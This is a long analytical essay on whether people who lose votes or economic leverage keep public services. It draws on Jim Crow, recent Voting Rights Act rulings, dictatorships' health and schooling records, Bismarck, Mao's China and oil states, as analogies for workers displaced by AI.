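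Naidu's results offer mixed support for this explanation. In counties along the Mississippi River, which relied heavily on Black farm labour, the number of Black teachers per child appears to have risen after the voting laws. In counties best suited to growing cotton, where employers also wanted Black workers, the number fell by more than average. Some employers may have paid for schools to keep workers, while others may have found it cheaper to cut school spending.

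People whose work nobody needs could not make this threat. Suppose a worker earns $60 a year and receives public services worth $20. The county cuts those services by $10, some workers leave, and wages rise by $4 for those who stay. A worker who stays loses $6 out of $80, or 7.5%. A displaced person with no wage and the same services would lose $10 out of $20, or half, and wages would not rise if other displaced people left.

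Moving away would also be harder for people displaced by AI. Southern planters wanted Black workers to stay, and employers elsewhere had work for them. A government that supported displaced people would save money if they left, and other governments would have little economic reason to admit them. The southern estimates therefore probably understate how far provision could fall for people who had lost both the vote and their economic leverage.

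Other differences suggest that displaced people would fare better than Black southerners did. Southern landowners profited from keeping workers poor and unable to leave. Laws made it harder for workers to change employers, and states leased out convicts as cheap labour. The owners of an automated economy would have no such reason to hold people back. The South was also poor, so paying for schools was a greater burden on its landowners than it might be on the owners of a much richer economy. Racism also made many white southerners willing to harm their Black neighbours, and displaced people need not face similar hostility.

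The southern case is strong evidence that people can lose services after losing the vote, even while employers need their labor, but it is weaker evidence about how much a richer society would cut them.

### Shelby County v. Holder

In 2013, Black voters kept the vote but lost some of their legal protection when *Shelby County v. Holder* ended the requirement for federal approval of voting changes. Within a day, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that federal authorities had blocked. Alabama and Mississippi soon followed, and local officials closed many polling stations, especially in areas with large Black populations.

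Researchers disagree about whether fewer people voted as a result. Billings, Braun and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Racial Impacts of Shelby County v. Holder on Voter Turnout*, examined the voting histories of registered voters from 2006 to 2018. They compared census blocks, areas about the size of a city block, within the same county. After the decision, turnout in blocks with a high share of Black residents fell by about one percentage point relative to blocks with none. The gap grew to nearly two points by 2018. It was also about two points in counties with larger Black and Hispanic populations, where politicians had most to gain from discouraging these voters. They found no consistent change in Hispanic turnout.

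Other studies found no fall in turnout. Komisarchik and White (2021) found that the affected places became more likely to require identification and to remove names from the voter rolls, but that Black and Hispanic turnout did not drop and may have risen. Raze (2022), using surveys, and Gibson (2020), using records from North Carolina, also found no decline. The new rules may have angered people and made them more determined to vote. Experiments suggest that such anger may not last, which is consistent with the growing gap that Billings and colleagues found.

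The studies also measure different things. Billings and colleagues compare Black neighbourhoods with white ones, while Komisarchik and White look at overall participation across counties. An average over all affected places could hide a fall in those where officials tried hardest to discourage voting. Billings and colleagues may also miss part of the effect, because their data exclude people whom officials had removed from the rolls before 2020. It seems most likely that participation fell slightly in some places.

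The evidence on incomes is much weaker. In *Disenfranchisement and Economic Inequality*, Aneja and Avenancio-León used a national survey to follow the pay of full-time government workers from 2008 to 2017. They estimate that the gap between white and Black workers' pay widened by 0.34 percentage points for each additional percentage point in a county's Black population share, but this estimate is not statistically significant. When they compared states that had needed federal approval to change their voting rules only with neighbouring states that had not, the estimate rose to 0.80 and was statistically significant.

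The larger figure is hard to believe. In a county where 20% of residents are Black, it implies that the pay gap widened by 16 percentage points within four years, after turnout fell by perhaps one or two points. Almost all of the effect came from federal workers, whose pay state politicians do not set. Aneja and Avenancio-León suggest that local activism had helped Black federal workers challenge discrimination and then weakened. That is possible, but if the loss of political power were the cause, the effect on state workers should be clearer, and the estimate for them was small and uncertain. The study also leaves out local government workers, whose employers were probably among those most affected by the decision. Aneja and Avenancio-León call their results preliminary, and the results are too weak to show that the decision reduced Black workers' pay.

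The decision still shows how quickly politicians can use a new opportunity to restrict voting. But it is weak evidence of what people would lose with the vote itself, because Black voters kept their ballots, their organisations and the right to sue, each of which could have limited the damage.

### Louisiana v. Callais

On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court weakened another part of the Voting Rights Act, Section 2, which lets voters anywhere in the country challenge election rules, including district boundaries. A legislature can split a minority among several districts so that its members can still vote but are too few in any district to win.

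The case began with a Louisiana congressional map in which only one of six districts had a Black majority. A federal judge found that the map probably violated the Voting Rights Act, so the state drew a second such district. Other voters then sued because the state had used race to draw it. The Supreme Court agreed with them, six to three, and ruled that the Act had never required a second district.

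To reach this result, the Supreme Court changed what voters must prove:

| | Before the ruling | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | The map gives minority voters less chance to elect the candidates they prefer | The evidence supports a "strong inference" that the state did this intentionally because of race |
| Alternative map | Shows that another district with a minority majority is possible | Must not use race, and must meet all the state's legitimate aims, including its political ones |
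| Voting patterns | Minority and white voters support different candidates | Party loyalty must not explain the difference |
| Past discrimination | Counts as part of the wider circumstances | Counts for much less than present intentional discrimination |

The requirement to separate race from party could matter most. Federal courts do not hear complaints that a map unfairly favours one party. If most Black voters support Democrats and most white voters support Republicans, a state whose map weakens Black votes can defend the map by arguing that it targeted Democrats.

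Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, argued that the Constitution forbids only intentional discrimination and that the South has changed greatly since 1965. Black turnout is now similar to that of other voters, and in two of the last five presidential elections it was higher than white turnout. Kagan replied that Congress had rewritten Section 2 in 1982 so that voters would not have to prove intent, which she called "well-nigh impossible". She imagined a 90% Black district that a legislature splits into six pieces, adding each to a different mostly white district. Its residents could still vote, but they would never again elect the representative they wanted.

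A legislature could do the same to displaced people if they lived mainly in a few towns. They would have even less legal protection, because the Voting Rights Act covers race and language groups, not people without work. The danger would be greatest early on, while displaced people were still a small minority.

The ruling affected the first elections after it less than many had expected. NPR's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* (2026) reports that the ruling raised the possibility of a record fall in the number of Black members of Congress, but Democratic gains in November 2026 prevented this for now. Alabama redrew the district of Shomari Figures, a Black Democrat, to favour Republicans, but Figures still won nearly 54% of the vote, according to News From The States' *Trump’s gerrymandering push flops as Democrats win redrawn seats* (2026). A party can overcome an unfavourable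 map in a strong year, but the map remains in place for weaker years.

It is too early to measure the ruling's effects on schools, health or incomes, because new districts must first change who holds office, and those politicians must then change budgets. Cascio and Washington needed about 15 years of spending records to trace the effects of the original Act.

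## What governments have provided without elections, and why

Many governments that never faced a competitive election have vaccinated children, built schools and paid pensions. Displaced people could therefore lose their political voice and still keep much of what they need, but only if such governments acted for reasons that would still apply after AI displaced workers.

### Child deaths under dictators

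Infants die much less often in democracies, but democracies are also richer. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Health Outcomes* (2025), a research review from Stanford University, cites a study by Patricio Navia and Thomas Zweifel that found 22.6 infant deaths per 1,000 births in democracies and 58.8 in dictatorships. When Navia and Zweifel allowed for other differences between the countries, the gap shrank to 4.6 deaths per 1,000 births.

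Ross (2006) argued in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* that even 4.6 was too high, because earlier studies had left out many of the most successful dictatorships. Researchers usually drop a country if part of its record is missing. Poor dictatorships such as Niger and Zambia had to publish statistics to get help from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Cuba and Saudi Arabia needed less help and published less. The table compares dictatorships by how complete their records were.

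| | Fuller records | Sparse records |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dictatorships | 54 | 26 |
| Income per person, 2000 | $3,198 | $5,984 |
| Child deaths per 1,000, 1970 | 206 | 161 |
| Child deaths per 1,000, 2000 | 125 | 85 |
| Fall in child deaths | 39% | 47% |

Ross assembled data on all 168 states with more than 200,000 people from 1970 to 2000, and filled the gaps, 18% of the data, with statistical estimates. Ross also compared each country with its own past and removed worldwide trends, since vaccines and cheap treatments were saving children under every kind of government. The benefit of democracy then almost disappeared, and was statistically clear in only one of 15 tests. Even in that test, a change from complete dictatorship to complete democracy cut child deaths by 0.2 per 1,000 a year, when they were already falling by 2 per 1,000 a year.

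Democracies do spend more on health and schools, so Ross had to explain why the money saved so few children. Much of it probably went to families who could already pay. Suppose a free clinic treats 100 children, and 90 of them have parents who would otherwise have paid a private doctor. Those parents save money, but only ten children get care they would have missed. In 43 of 45 developing countries surveyed, the richest fifth of families used public facilities for childbirth more than the poorest fifth did, and democracies were no better than dictatorships at reaching the poor.

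Ross's estimates for missing years rely on countries that did publish data, and secretive governments may differ from those countries in ways nobody recorded. Comparing a country with its own past over 30 years could also miss benefits that build up slowly. Martel García (2014) disputes Ross's result in a replication, *Democracy is good for the poor*.

### Health gains from longer experience of democracy

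Gerring, Thacker and Alfaro (2012), in *Democracy and Human Development*, agreed with Ross that a country's level of democracy in a given year has little effect on infant deaths. But they found deaths were lower in countries that had accumulated more experience of democracy over the past century. Gerring later reported that this result was fragile. In a stricter test, it appeared only in data from 1960 onwards, and only without a standard correction for how similar a country's figures are from one year to the next.

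That admission comes from *Electoral Democracy and Human Development* (Gerring, Knutsen and colleagues, 2016), which studied about 150 countries from 1900 onwards using a new measure of electoral democracy. The measure is the product of five scores, each from 0 to 1, for clean elections, an elected leader, the share of people who can vote, freedom to organise and freedom of expression. Multiplying the scores keeps the result low for a dictatorship that lets everyone vote in rigged elections. For example, a country that scores 0.9 on four parts and 0.1 on clean elections has an average of 0.74 but a product of only 0.07.

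On this measure, democracy had a large effect. For a country with an income of $1,000 per person and no democratic history, the model predicts that a rapid move to high-quality democracy would cut infant deaths from 93 to 49 per 1,000 births within ten years. Few countries change that much, and a simpler analysis, which counts only the current level of democracy, implies a fall of about 20% for the largest possible change. The result held when Gerring and colleagues filled in missing data, as Ross had done, but disappeared when they averaged the five scores instead of multiplying them. They had a good theoretical reason to multiply, but the result is somewhat less certain because it depends on that choice.

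Adults may gain more from democracy than infants do. *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, 2019) compared 15 countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2000 with weighted averages of 55 that stayed autocratic. Ten years after the change, life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, was 3% higher in the new democracies. For a 15-year-old who could otherwise expect to live another 55 years, that would be about 20 more months.

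Bollyky and colleagues also looked at causes of death in 170 countries. The average country's growth in democratic experience between 1995 and 2015 was associated with about 10% fewer deaths from heart disease and stroke, but with no clear change in deaths from HIV or childbirth. Their explanation is that foreign donors pay to fight HIV and childhood infections even in dictatorships, while treating high blood pressure requires clinics and medicines that a government must fund itself for decades. Ethiopia and Rwanda, which received a great deal of foreign aid and had very little democracy, both gained at least ten years of life expectancy between 1996 and 2016.

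Some of the best evidence on whether democracy reduces infant deaths comes from African families. Kudamatsu studied 28 African countries and compared babies born to the same mother before and after democratisation, which ruled out differences between families as an explanation. Infant deaths fell by about 12%, according to Democracy Action Lab, but there was no such fall where a dictator held fraudulent elections. Ho, Mabeu and Pongou (2026), in *Democracy Reduces Inequality*, found that the most vulnerable African infants gained most, which contradicts Ross's view that the benefits miss the poor. Researchers also disagree about rigged elections. The political scientist Michael Miller, in *Electoral Authoritarianism and Human Development*, finds that dictatorships with multiparty elections have better infant survival and literacy than those without.

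Averages also hide large differences between countries. Ramos, Flores and Ross (2020), in *Where has democracy helped the poor?*, examined 61 countries individually. Child deaths fell after democratisation in 21 of them, rose in eight and did not measurably change in 32. Democracy probably improves health on average, but most of the worldwide fall in child deaths did not depend on it.

### Schools before votes

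Dictatorships have an even stronger record on primary schools. *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (Paglayan 2021) uses records from 109 countries over 200 years. Central governments typically began to regulate primary schools about a century before their country first became a democracy. Ten years before the transition to democracy, on average, more than two thirds of school-age children were already enrolled.

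Earlier researchers had credited democracy with the spread of schooling, partly because many of their records started in the 1960s, when enrolment was rising almost everywhere. Paglayan used longer records and difference-in-differences, and found that, on average, becoming a democracy had little or no effect on primary enrolment.

Democracy expanded primary schooling where most children lacked it, but in three quarters of new democracies most children already had it. Voters in those countries got more secondary schools instead, even though a sizeable minority of children still had no primary school place. Displaced people could be left out in the same way if they were a minority and most voters already had what displaced people needed.

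### Skilled workers

Employers may support schools because educated workers make their machines more productive. Galor and Moav (2006) use this idea in *Das Human-Kapital* to explain why factory owners in 19th-century Europe came to favour public education. In their model, a tax on inherited wealth pays for schools, which leaves less money for machines. Owners and workers each receive a fixed share of output, so both groups are richest at the tax rate that maximises output and have no reason to fight over it.

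A simplified version shows when owners would pay. Let

*output = √(machines × skills)*

and suppose that owners receive half of output. Workers have 25 units of skill without schools, and each unit of money spent on schools adds four.

| Owners' savings | Spent on schools | Left for machines | Workers' skills | Output | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 29 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
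| 100 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 36 | 64 | 169 | 104 | 52 |

Paying for schools makes owners poorer when machines are scarce. Once machines are plentiful, a shortage of skilled workers limits production, and owners more than double their income by giving up about a third of their machines to fund schools.

Galor and Moav tested the argument on a British parliamentary vote on the Education Act of 1902. Members from counties whose industries used more skilled labour were more likely to support it. This is good evidence that employers' interests mattered, but these members also had voters to please. The Soviet Union under Stalin is a clearer example of the same motive because it had no competitive elections. It expanded primary schooling rapidly in the 1920s and 1930s, partly because its Five Year Plans required skilled workers of every kind.

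Full automation would remove this motive. If each machine produced one unit of output without any workers, owners with 100 units of savings would earn 100 by spending everything on machines. Spending 36 on schools would cut their income to 64. They might still pay to train a few specialists, but would have no commercial reason to educate anyone else.

### Healthy recruits

Rulers also had a reason to care about poor children's health because they needed soldiers. In 1828 a Prussian general, Heinrich von Horn, warned the king that factory districts could not supply their share of fit recruits, and blamed night work by children. Prussia had no national parliament, but in 1839 it banned factory work for children under nine and limited older children to ten hours a day. Historians disagree about how much the general's complaint mattered, since the law came 11 years later and education officials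 also wanted children in school.

Britain acted faster after the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, during which the army rejected large numbers of volunteers as unfit. In 1906 Parliament allowed councils to provide school meals, and the following year it introduced medical inspections in schools.

Statistical evidence also supports military motives. *Education and Military Rivalry* (Aghion and colleagues, 2019) examined European countries over about 150 years and a wider group of countries since the Second World War. It found that governments invested more in education when they faced a military threat. This effect was stronger in democracies, so the need for soldiers seems to have worked partly through elections and not simply as a substitute for them.

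Armies of drones would need engineers and factories, but not millions of healthy young people. A government that expected machines to do its fighting would lose this reason to feed schoolchildren, even if it faced a dangerous enemy.

### Schools that taught obedience

Frederick II of Prussia extended compulsory schooling in the countryside in 1763. Paglayan thinks he wanted to pacify restless subjects rather than train soldiers, according to *Raised to Obey*, the Cato Institute's review of her book on the subject. Industry and armies do not explain the earliest public schools well. Military explanations are the more plausible of the two, because the decree came just after the Seven Years' War. Prussia did not have many factories until long afterwards, and some rulers of the period said schools should take care not to encourage industry or social mobility.

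Paglayan (2022) argues in *Education or Indoctrination* that governments turned to mass schooling after internal violence frightened them. Soldiers or concessions could end a revolt, but neither would stop the next generation from rebelling. Schools could teach children to obey before they were old enough to fight. France passed its first national primary school law in 1833, three years after a revolution, and officials in France and Prussia described the purpose of schooling as "moral education".

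Paglayan found that primary schooling in Europe and Latin America expanded faster after civil wars than before them. Governments may have expanded schools as part of general rebuilding, but Paglayan also cites the rulers' own words, which together with the timing make a desire for order a convincing part of the explanation. UC San Diego's *Education Systems Were First Designed to Suppress Dissent* reports that her data cover 40 countries and that democracies, including the United States, also used schools to suppress dissent.

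People without jobs can still rebel, so this motive could survive automation. But it gives rulers little reason to teach well. Across countries, the correlation between young people's years of schooling and their maths scores is only 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match. A government that wanted obedience might also find it cheaper to send propaganda to everyone's phone than to employ teachers in every village.

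### Bismarck's insurance

Otto von Bismarck, Germany's chancellor, used pensions and health care to weaken the socialists. The government had banned socialist organisations and newspapers in 1878. It then introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and pensions in 1889. Bismarck argued that people who could look forward to a pension would be more content and easier to manage.

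Bismarck's health insurance helped workers. *Bismarck's Health Insurance and the Mortality Decline* (Bauernschuster, Driva and Hornung, 2020) found that deaths among manual workers fell relative to those among civil servants, whom the new scheme did not cover. But the insurance did not win workers over. The socialists' share of the vote rose from 6% in 1881 to almost 20% in 1890, when the ban on socialist organizations lapsed and Bismarck left office. His successors kept the insurance anyway, which is encouraging, although they faced a larger socialist party than he had.

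Through these laws, a powerful German government provided welfare to people it wanted to keep out of power. Governments would still have that reason to provide welfare after automation, as long as displaced people could threaten the state. But Germany's elected parliament had to approve the laws, so the case does not show what a ruler would do with no voters at all.

Two features of the scheme make it less reassuring. Workers paid two thirds of the contributions for sickness insurance and employers paid the rest, so Bismarck was mostly making workers insure themselves out of their wages. Displaced people would have no wages, so someone else would have to pay the whole cost. The law also left out most farm workers at first. They were often poorer than factory workers but much less likely to join a socialist party.

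Brazil's military government went further in 1971 by giving pensions to elderly farm workers who had paid no contributions. It funded these partly with a payroll tax on city employers. An unelected government can therefore support people who have not paid in, but this one still relied on other people's wages to do it.

### China's health gains and its famine

Under Mao Zedong, China made perhaps the fastest sustained gain in life expectancy ever recorded. Life expectancy at birth rose from 35–40 years in 1949 to 65.5 years in 1980. The government ran mass campaigns against infectious disease, and "barefoot doctors", villagers with a few months' training, treated common illnesses. *An Exploration of China's Mortality Decline under Mao* (Babiarz, Eggleston and colleagues, 2015) compared records from different provinces and linked 55 to 70% of the fall in child deaths to public health campaigns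 and rising school enrolment, though it describes this estimate as exploratory.

China's achievement looks even larger in comparison with India, which was also poor but held free elections. Drèze and Sen (1989), in *Hunger and Public Action*, noted that in the mid-1980s about 12 in every 1,000 Indians died each year, compared with 7 in every 1,000 Chinese. In a population of 781 million, that difference came to 3.9 million extra deaths a year. Over eight years, it would exceed the estimated 29.5 million deaths in China's famine. Anyone who relies on elections to protect the poor has to explain this comparison, although it fits Sen's distinction between famine and chronic hunger.

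The same Chinese government that cut ordinary deaths so quickly also caused the famine. It moved farmers into large communes and took many of them from the fields to make steel. Local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and the state collected grain based on these false figures. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) found that the countryside as a whole kept enough food to avoid a severe famine. More people died in areas that grew more food per person, because the government demanded a larger share from them and did not reduce its demands when the harvest was poor.

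Chinese farmers starved while the whole country depended on their grain. They could not safely withhold it, organise against the officials who took it or vote them out. Economic leverage protects people only if they can refuse to supply what others need. Displaced people would have less leverage in theory than these farmers had, but the difference in practice might be small.

China's rulers provided health care and schools because they wanted productive workers and loyal citizens, and many also believed in equality. The political scientist Dulce Manzano counts 46% of dictatorships between 1960 and 2000 as championing a left-wing ideology that favoured the poor. A ruler who sincerely believes in equality has a reason to provide for people whose work nobody needs, so this motive could survive automation. But the same ideology also drove the communes, and powerless people cannot stop a ruler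 or a successor from changing course.

Governments can withdraw such support quickly, as China did with rural health care. In the late 1970s, cooperative health schemes funded by communes covered about 90% of villages. The government then broke up the communes as part of its market reforms, and by the mid-1980s the schemes covered about 5%. Farm incomes were rising fast, so the cut was not a result of the country becoming poorer. Bollyky and colleagues note that from 1980 to 2000, life expectancy in China was lower than its level of development would predict. It improved relative to that level only later, when the government spent more on health.

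### Buying quiet or enforcing it

Rulers who want skilled workers or strong soldiers have to make people more capable, which usually means providing decent schools and health care. If they only want people to stay quiet, they can spend less and don't have to treat everyone alike.

Suppose a ruler could keep a town of 1,000 displaced people quiet by paying each of them $5,000 a year, or $5 million in total. If only 50 of them could organise a revolt, the ruler could pay just those people $20,000 each, or $1 million in total. If cameras and automated policing could keep the town quiet for $300,000, a ruler who cared only about doing so at the lowest cost would choose them and pay the residents nothing.

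China's government has responded to the threat of unrest with both welfare and surveillance. Jennifer Pan (2020) found in *Welfare for Autocrats* that local officials gave some of the money meant for the poorest households to people they considered likely to cause trouble, partly so that they could watch them. Beraja and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest and that the technology reduced later protests. If AI makes enforcement even cheaper, fear of unrest will still give rulers a reason to control people, but less reason to provide for them.

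Rulers have a reason to prevent infectious disease even among people whose work and obedience they don't need. Democracy Action Lab cites research by Simon Wigley and Arzu Akkoyunlu-Wigley, who argue that richer citizens benefit when poor children are healthy, partly because vaccinating them stops diseases from spreading. Displaced people could still pass infections to the owners of AI companies, even if nobody needed their labour. That would be a lasting reason to pay for vaccines and clean water, but not for cancer treatment, pensions or an adequate diet.

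## States whose income does not depend on their people's work

Drago and Laine's intelligence curse relies on an analogy with oil states, whose governments can pay their bills without most people's work. Displaced people would have good reason to worry if such governments usually neglected their people, but these governments' records vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a single autocratic ruler and resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year from 1995 to 2014. By 2010, about one child in 110 died young in Oman, compared with one in nine in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, use this pair to show that similar oil wealth can lead to either welfare or neglect.

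### How a rentier state works

Oil often sells for far more than it costs to extract, and economists call the difference rent. In a rentier state, the government collects most of this rent by selling the oil through a national company or by charging private companies royalties. The money goes to the treasury, or to accounts the ruler controls, without passing through citizens' hands. National oil companies can keep their dealings secret, so citizens may not know how much money comes in.

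A government with a large income from a source such as oil can keep taxes low, so its people have less tax to withhold in protest. Suppose two governments each spend $30 billion a year, and one raises 90% of it from taxes while the other raises 10%. If people refused to pay a third of their taxes, the first government would lose $9 billion and the second $1 billion. The second government could ignore the protest, or use oil money to buy off the protest's leaders with jobs and contracts.

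Stephen Holmes applies this reasoning to automation in *The AI curse* (2026). Holmes thinks rulers could lose their reason to accept representation well before AI makes everyone's work worthless, because that only requires elites to depend less on other people.

Rentier theory predicts that people will lose bargaining power, but researchers disagree about what the state will give them. Some expect rulers to buy obedience with generous welfare. Others expect a small elite to keep the money, since it can get rich without a healthy or educated workforce.

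### Does oil prevent democracy?

*The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Michael Ross's 2013 review of research on oil and politics, concludes that oil makes dictatorships last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged this view. They argued that earlier studies compared countries that differed in too many other ways. A country may have had a weak parliament long before anyone found oil there, so oil need not be the reason it is a dictatorship now. They used data going back to 1800, accounted for permanent differences between countries, and found no sign that oil held democracy back. They also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals individually, and in only eight did democracy tend to decline as resource income rose.

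Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right about most of the period but wrong about recent decades. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments across the developing world seized their oil industries or renegotiated the contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

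From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers. The difference was fivefold when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers.

They also object that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country analysis, about half of their study, had no comparison group. Oil states became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries democratized further and faster.

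Andersen and Ross make the better case, but the size of the effect is uncertain. They found that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person reduced a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if they assumed that the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if they assumed 1984. They acknowledge that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. The end of the Cold War brought democracy to many countries with little oil, and their controls for the spread of democracy may not fully remove the effect of this. They estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy over time, even among oil producers after 1984.

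The evidence that oil keeps dictators in power is stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find oil has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), cited in *The Intelligence Curse*, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already highly democratic did not. These findings offer some reassurance for displaced people in established democracies. But most people in oil-rich democracies still have jobs, so these studies cannot show whether democracy would survive if the state needed neither its people's taxes nor their work.

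### Does oil cost children their lives?

Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, examined countries that had little resource wealth until a major discovery after 1950. Once extraction began, average income rose and stayed higher, education improved and fewer infants died, while democracy weakened. This is direct evidence against the claim that provision must fall when political voice does. If people lost material security whenever they lost bargaining power, oil should have made children less healthy, or at least less healthy than the country's wealth would allow.

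Other studies have found that oil harms children. *The resource curse and child mortality, 1961–2011* compared 167 countries and found that those with little oil did better at reducing deaths before age five. *Oil discoveries and gender inequality* studied 136 countries from 1951 to 2010 and found that infant deaths rose after giant oil discoveries.

Some of these results are compatible. An oil discovery could reduce child deaths by making a country richer, even if oil states still improve more slowly than countries that tax their people. But the two studies of discoveries disagree about whether infant deaths rose or fell, possibly because Smith left out countries that were already rich in resources. In those countries, another oilfield might do less to raise incomes and more to enrich the people already in charge.

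*When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* (2021) found that oil was most harmful to children in dictatorships whose leaders did not expect to stay in power for long. A ruler who fears a coup next year has more reason to pay off generals than to train nurses. But secure rulers are not always generous, as Equatorial Guinea under Teodoro Obiang, its ruler since 1979, illustrates.

On this evidence, oil wealth does not reliably make people worse off than they would have been without it. There is stronger evidence that many oil states do much less for their people than they could afford.

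### Oil money and tax money in Colombia

Comparisons between countries cannot easily separate the effect of oil money from the effect of bad government. Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, separated them better by studying Colombian municipalities, which have elected mayors and receive both local taxes and oil royalties. If local officials are simply incompetent or corrupt, we would expect them to waste money from both sources.

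Martínez needed changes in revenue that the municipalities had not caused. For taxes, he used updates to the official register of property values. A national agency largely decided when each municipality got an update, and an update raised property tax revenue by about 25%. For royalties, he used changes in the world price of oil, which Colombia is too small a producer to influence. When the price peaked in 2008, the average oil municipality received 100,000 pesos (about $50) more per resident than in 2005.

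The table shows the estimated effect of an extra 10,000 pesos per resident, about $5 at the time.

| Outcome | From property tax | From oil royalties |
|---|---|---|
| School enrolment | 1.4% higher | No clear change |
| Water quality index | 14% higher | No clear change |
| Infant deaths | No clear change | No clear change |

Royalties did not measurably improve these services, even though the law required municipalities to spend the money on education, health and water. Martínez found no improvement in oil municipalities even after seven years, so delay does not seem to be the reason. Higher royalties did make a national watchdog more likely to prosecute the mayor and remove him from office.

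Most persuasively, oil municipalities also improved their services when their property tax revenue rose, so the same kind of local government apparently used tax money well and oil money badly. Martínez argues that people watch a government more closely when it spends their taxes. The direct evidence for this is weaker. Protests about public services became more common after tax revenue rose and less common after royalties rose, but the difference was not statistically clear.

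Castaneda studied a later reform that changed which Colombian municipalities received royalties. Those that gained royalties collected less tax, so their total income did not change. This supports the first part of rentier theory, since local governments used outside money to tax people less. There is also some evidence that royalties reduced poverty and improved health and schooling after the reform, so the earlier failures were not inevitable.

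Governments do not always waste outside money. Martínez cites research by Borge and colleagues, who found that Norwegian municipalities used hydropower income at least as efficiently as their other revenue. Norway's stronger institutions may explain why.

Colombians had votes and jobs throughout, so the study isolates the effect of where the government's money comes from, which famine research and suffrage reforms do not. It suggests that voting does less for people when the government spends money they did not pay in taxes. If taxes on AI companies replaced taxes on wages, displaced people might keep the vote but watch less closely where the money went. However, they would depend on that money for their whole income, which could make them watch it more closely than Colombians watched oil royalties.

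### Why oil states differ so much

The table compares four oil states using approximate figures for the early 2020s. Income per person is total output divided by population, so it includes money that most residents never receive.

| Country | Income per person | Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | Who controls the oil money | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | $90,000 | 2 | Elected parliament | Residents generally, through public services and pensions |
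| Qatar | $80,000 | 5 | Ruling emir | Mainly citizens, through state jobs, free services and housing support |
| Oman | Over $20,000 | 10 | Sultan | Mainly citizens, through state jobs and public services |
| Equatorial Guinea | $7,000 | 70 | President and his associates | Mostly a small elite |

Equatorial Guinea is now much poorer than the others, but it was far richer during its oil boom and still did little for most of its people. Its child death rate fell from 263 per 1,000 in 1971 to 109 in 2010. The average that year for sub-Saharan Africa, a much poorer region, was 89.

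The best explanation for Norway's success with oil is that its institutions were older. According to the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, the country already had a stable democracy, a competent civil service, working courts and a critical press when it found oil. Parliament did not have to build these while politicians were fighting over the money.

Institutions cannot explain why Oman shared its oil income, because in 1970 it was poor and undemocratic and had very few schools or hospitals. A small population helps, because the same income provides more for each person. A state with $30 billion of oil income could give $100,000 each to 300,000 citizens, but only $1,000 each to 30 million. But Equatorial Guinea also has a small population and had about the same resource income per person as Oman, and its ruler still did not share the money.

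Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provide welfare when they fear revolt. When Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970, rebels in the southern region of Dhofar were trying to overthrow the monarchy. He fought them with foreign help while expanding public services. Obiang faced plots from within the elite but no comparable popular uprising, so he had more reason to pay off insiders. This explanation fits the two countries better than income or population does. Bismarck introduced social insurance for a similar reason, but Oman's rulers could pay for welfare without taxing workers.

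Fear of revolt may not keep rulers supporting their people for long, though. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that rulers can always go back to repression, and that surveillance and drones could let them do so cheaply. Oman is partly a counterexample, because its public services kept growing for decades after the rebellion ended in the mid-1970s. Once people expect free schools and hospitals, taking them away may cause the unrest that the services were meant to prevent.

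### Citizens and non-citizens in the Gulf

National averages obscure a sharp division in the Gulf monarchies between citizens and migrant workers. Citizens make up about a tenth of Qatar's population and less than a third of Kuwait's. Most other residents are migrant workers, who do nearly all private-sector work.

Gulf citizens are probably the closest existing match to people whose labour the economy does not need. Most employed citizens in Kuwait and Qatar work for the state, often in jobs that exist partly to share out oil money. Employers could replace many of them with lower-paid foreigners. Yet these citizens have high incomes and free health care, even in Qatar, where they have very little say in how the government spends its money.

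By contrast, the economy would stop without migrant workers, but they cannot vote, and many cannot safely strike. Under the sponsorship system, a worker's right to stay has traditionally depended on an employer, although Qatar and some of its neighbours have loosened the rules. Migrants receive wages and some medical care, but little of the oil income. If they lose their jobs, they usually have to leave.

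In the Gulf, being a citizen matters more for material welfare than being useful. This seriously weakens the claim that governments only look after people they need. But Gulf citizens do have some power. They belong to families and tribes whose loyalty the rulers value, and some serve in the army and police. They are also few, while people displaced by AI could be most of the population.

Child death rates are a poor measure of how migrants live, because many migrants leave their children in their home countries. Workers who become seriously ill may also go home, so the host country's health statistics can make migrants' lives look better than they are.

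Kuwait's stateless residents, known as the Bidoon, show what can happen to people outside the protected group who have nowhere else to go. Many of the roughly 100,000 Bidoon come from families that failed to register as citizens around the time of independence in 1961. They once had access to many of the same services as citizens, but in the 1980s the government began to treat them as illegal residents and restricted their access to state schools, health care and jobs. Bidoon men still filled much of the army's lower ranks at the time, so being needed as soldiers did not protect them.

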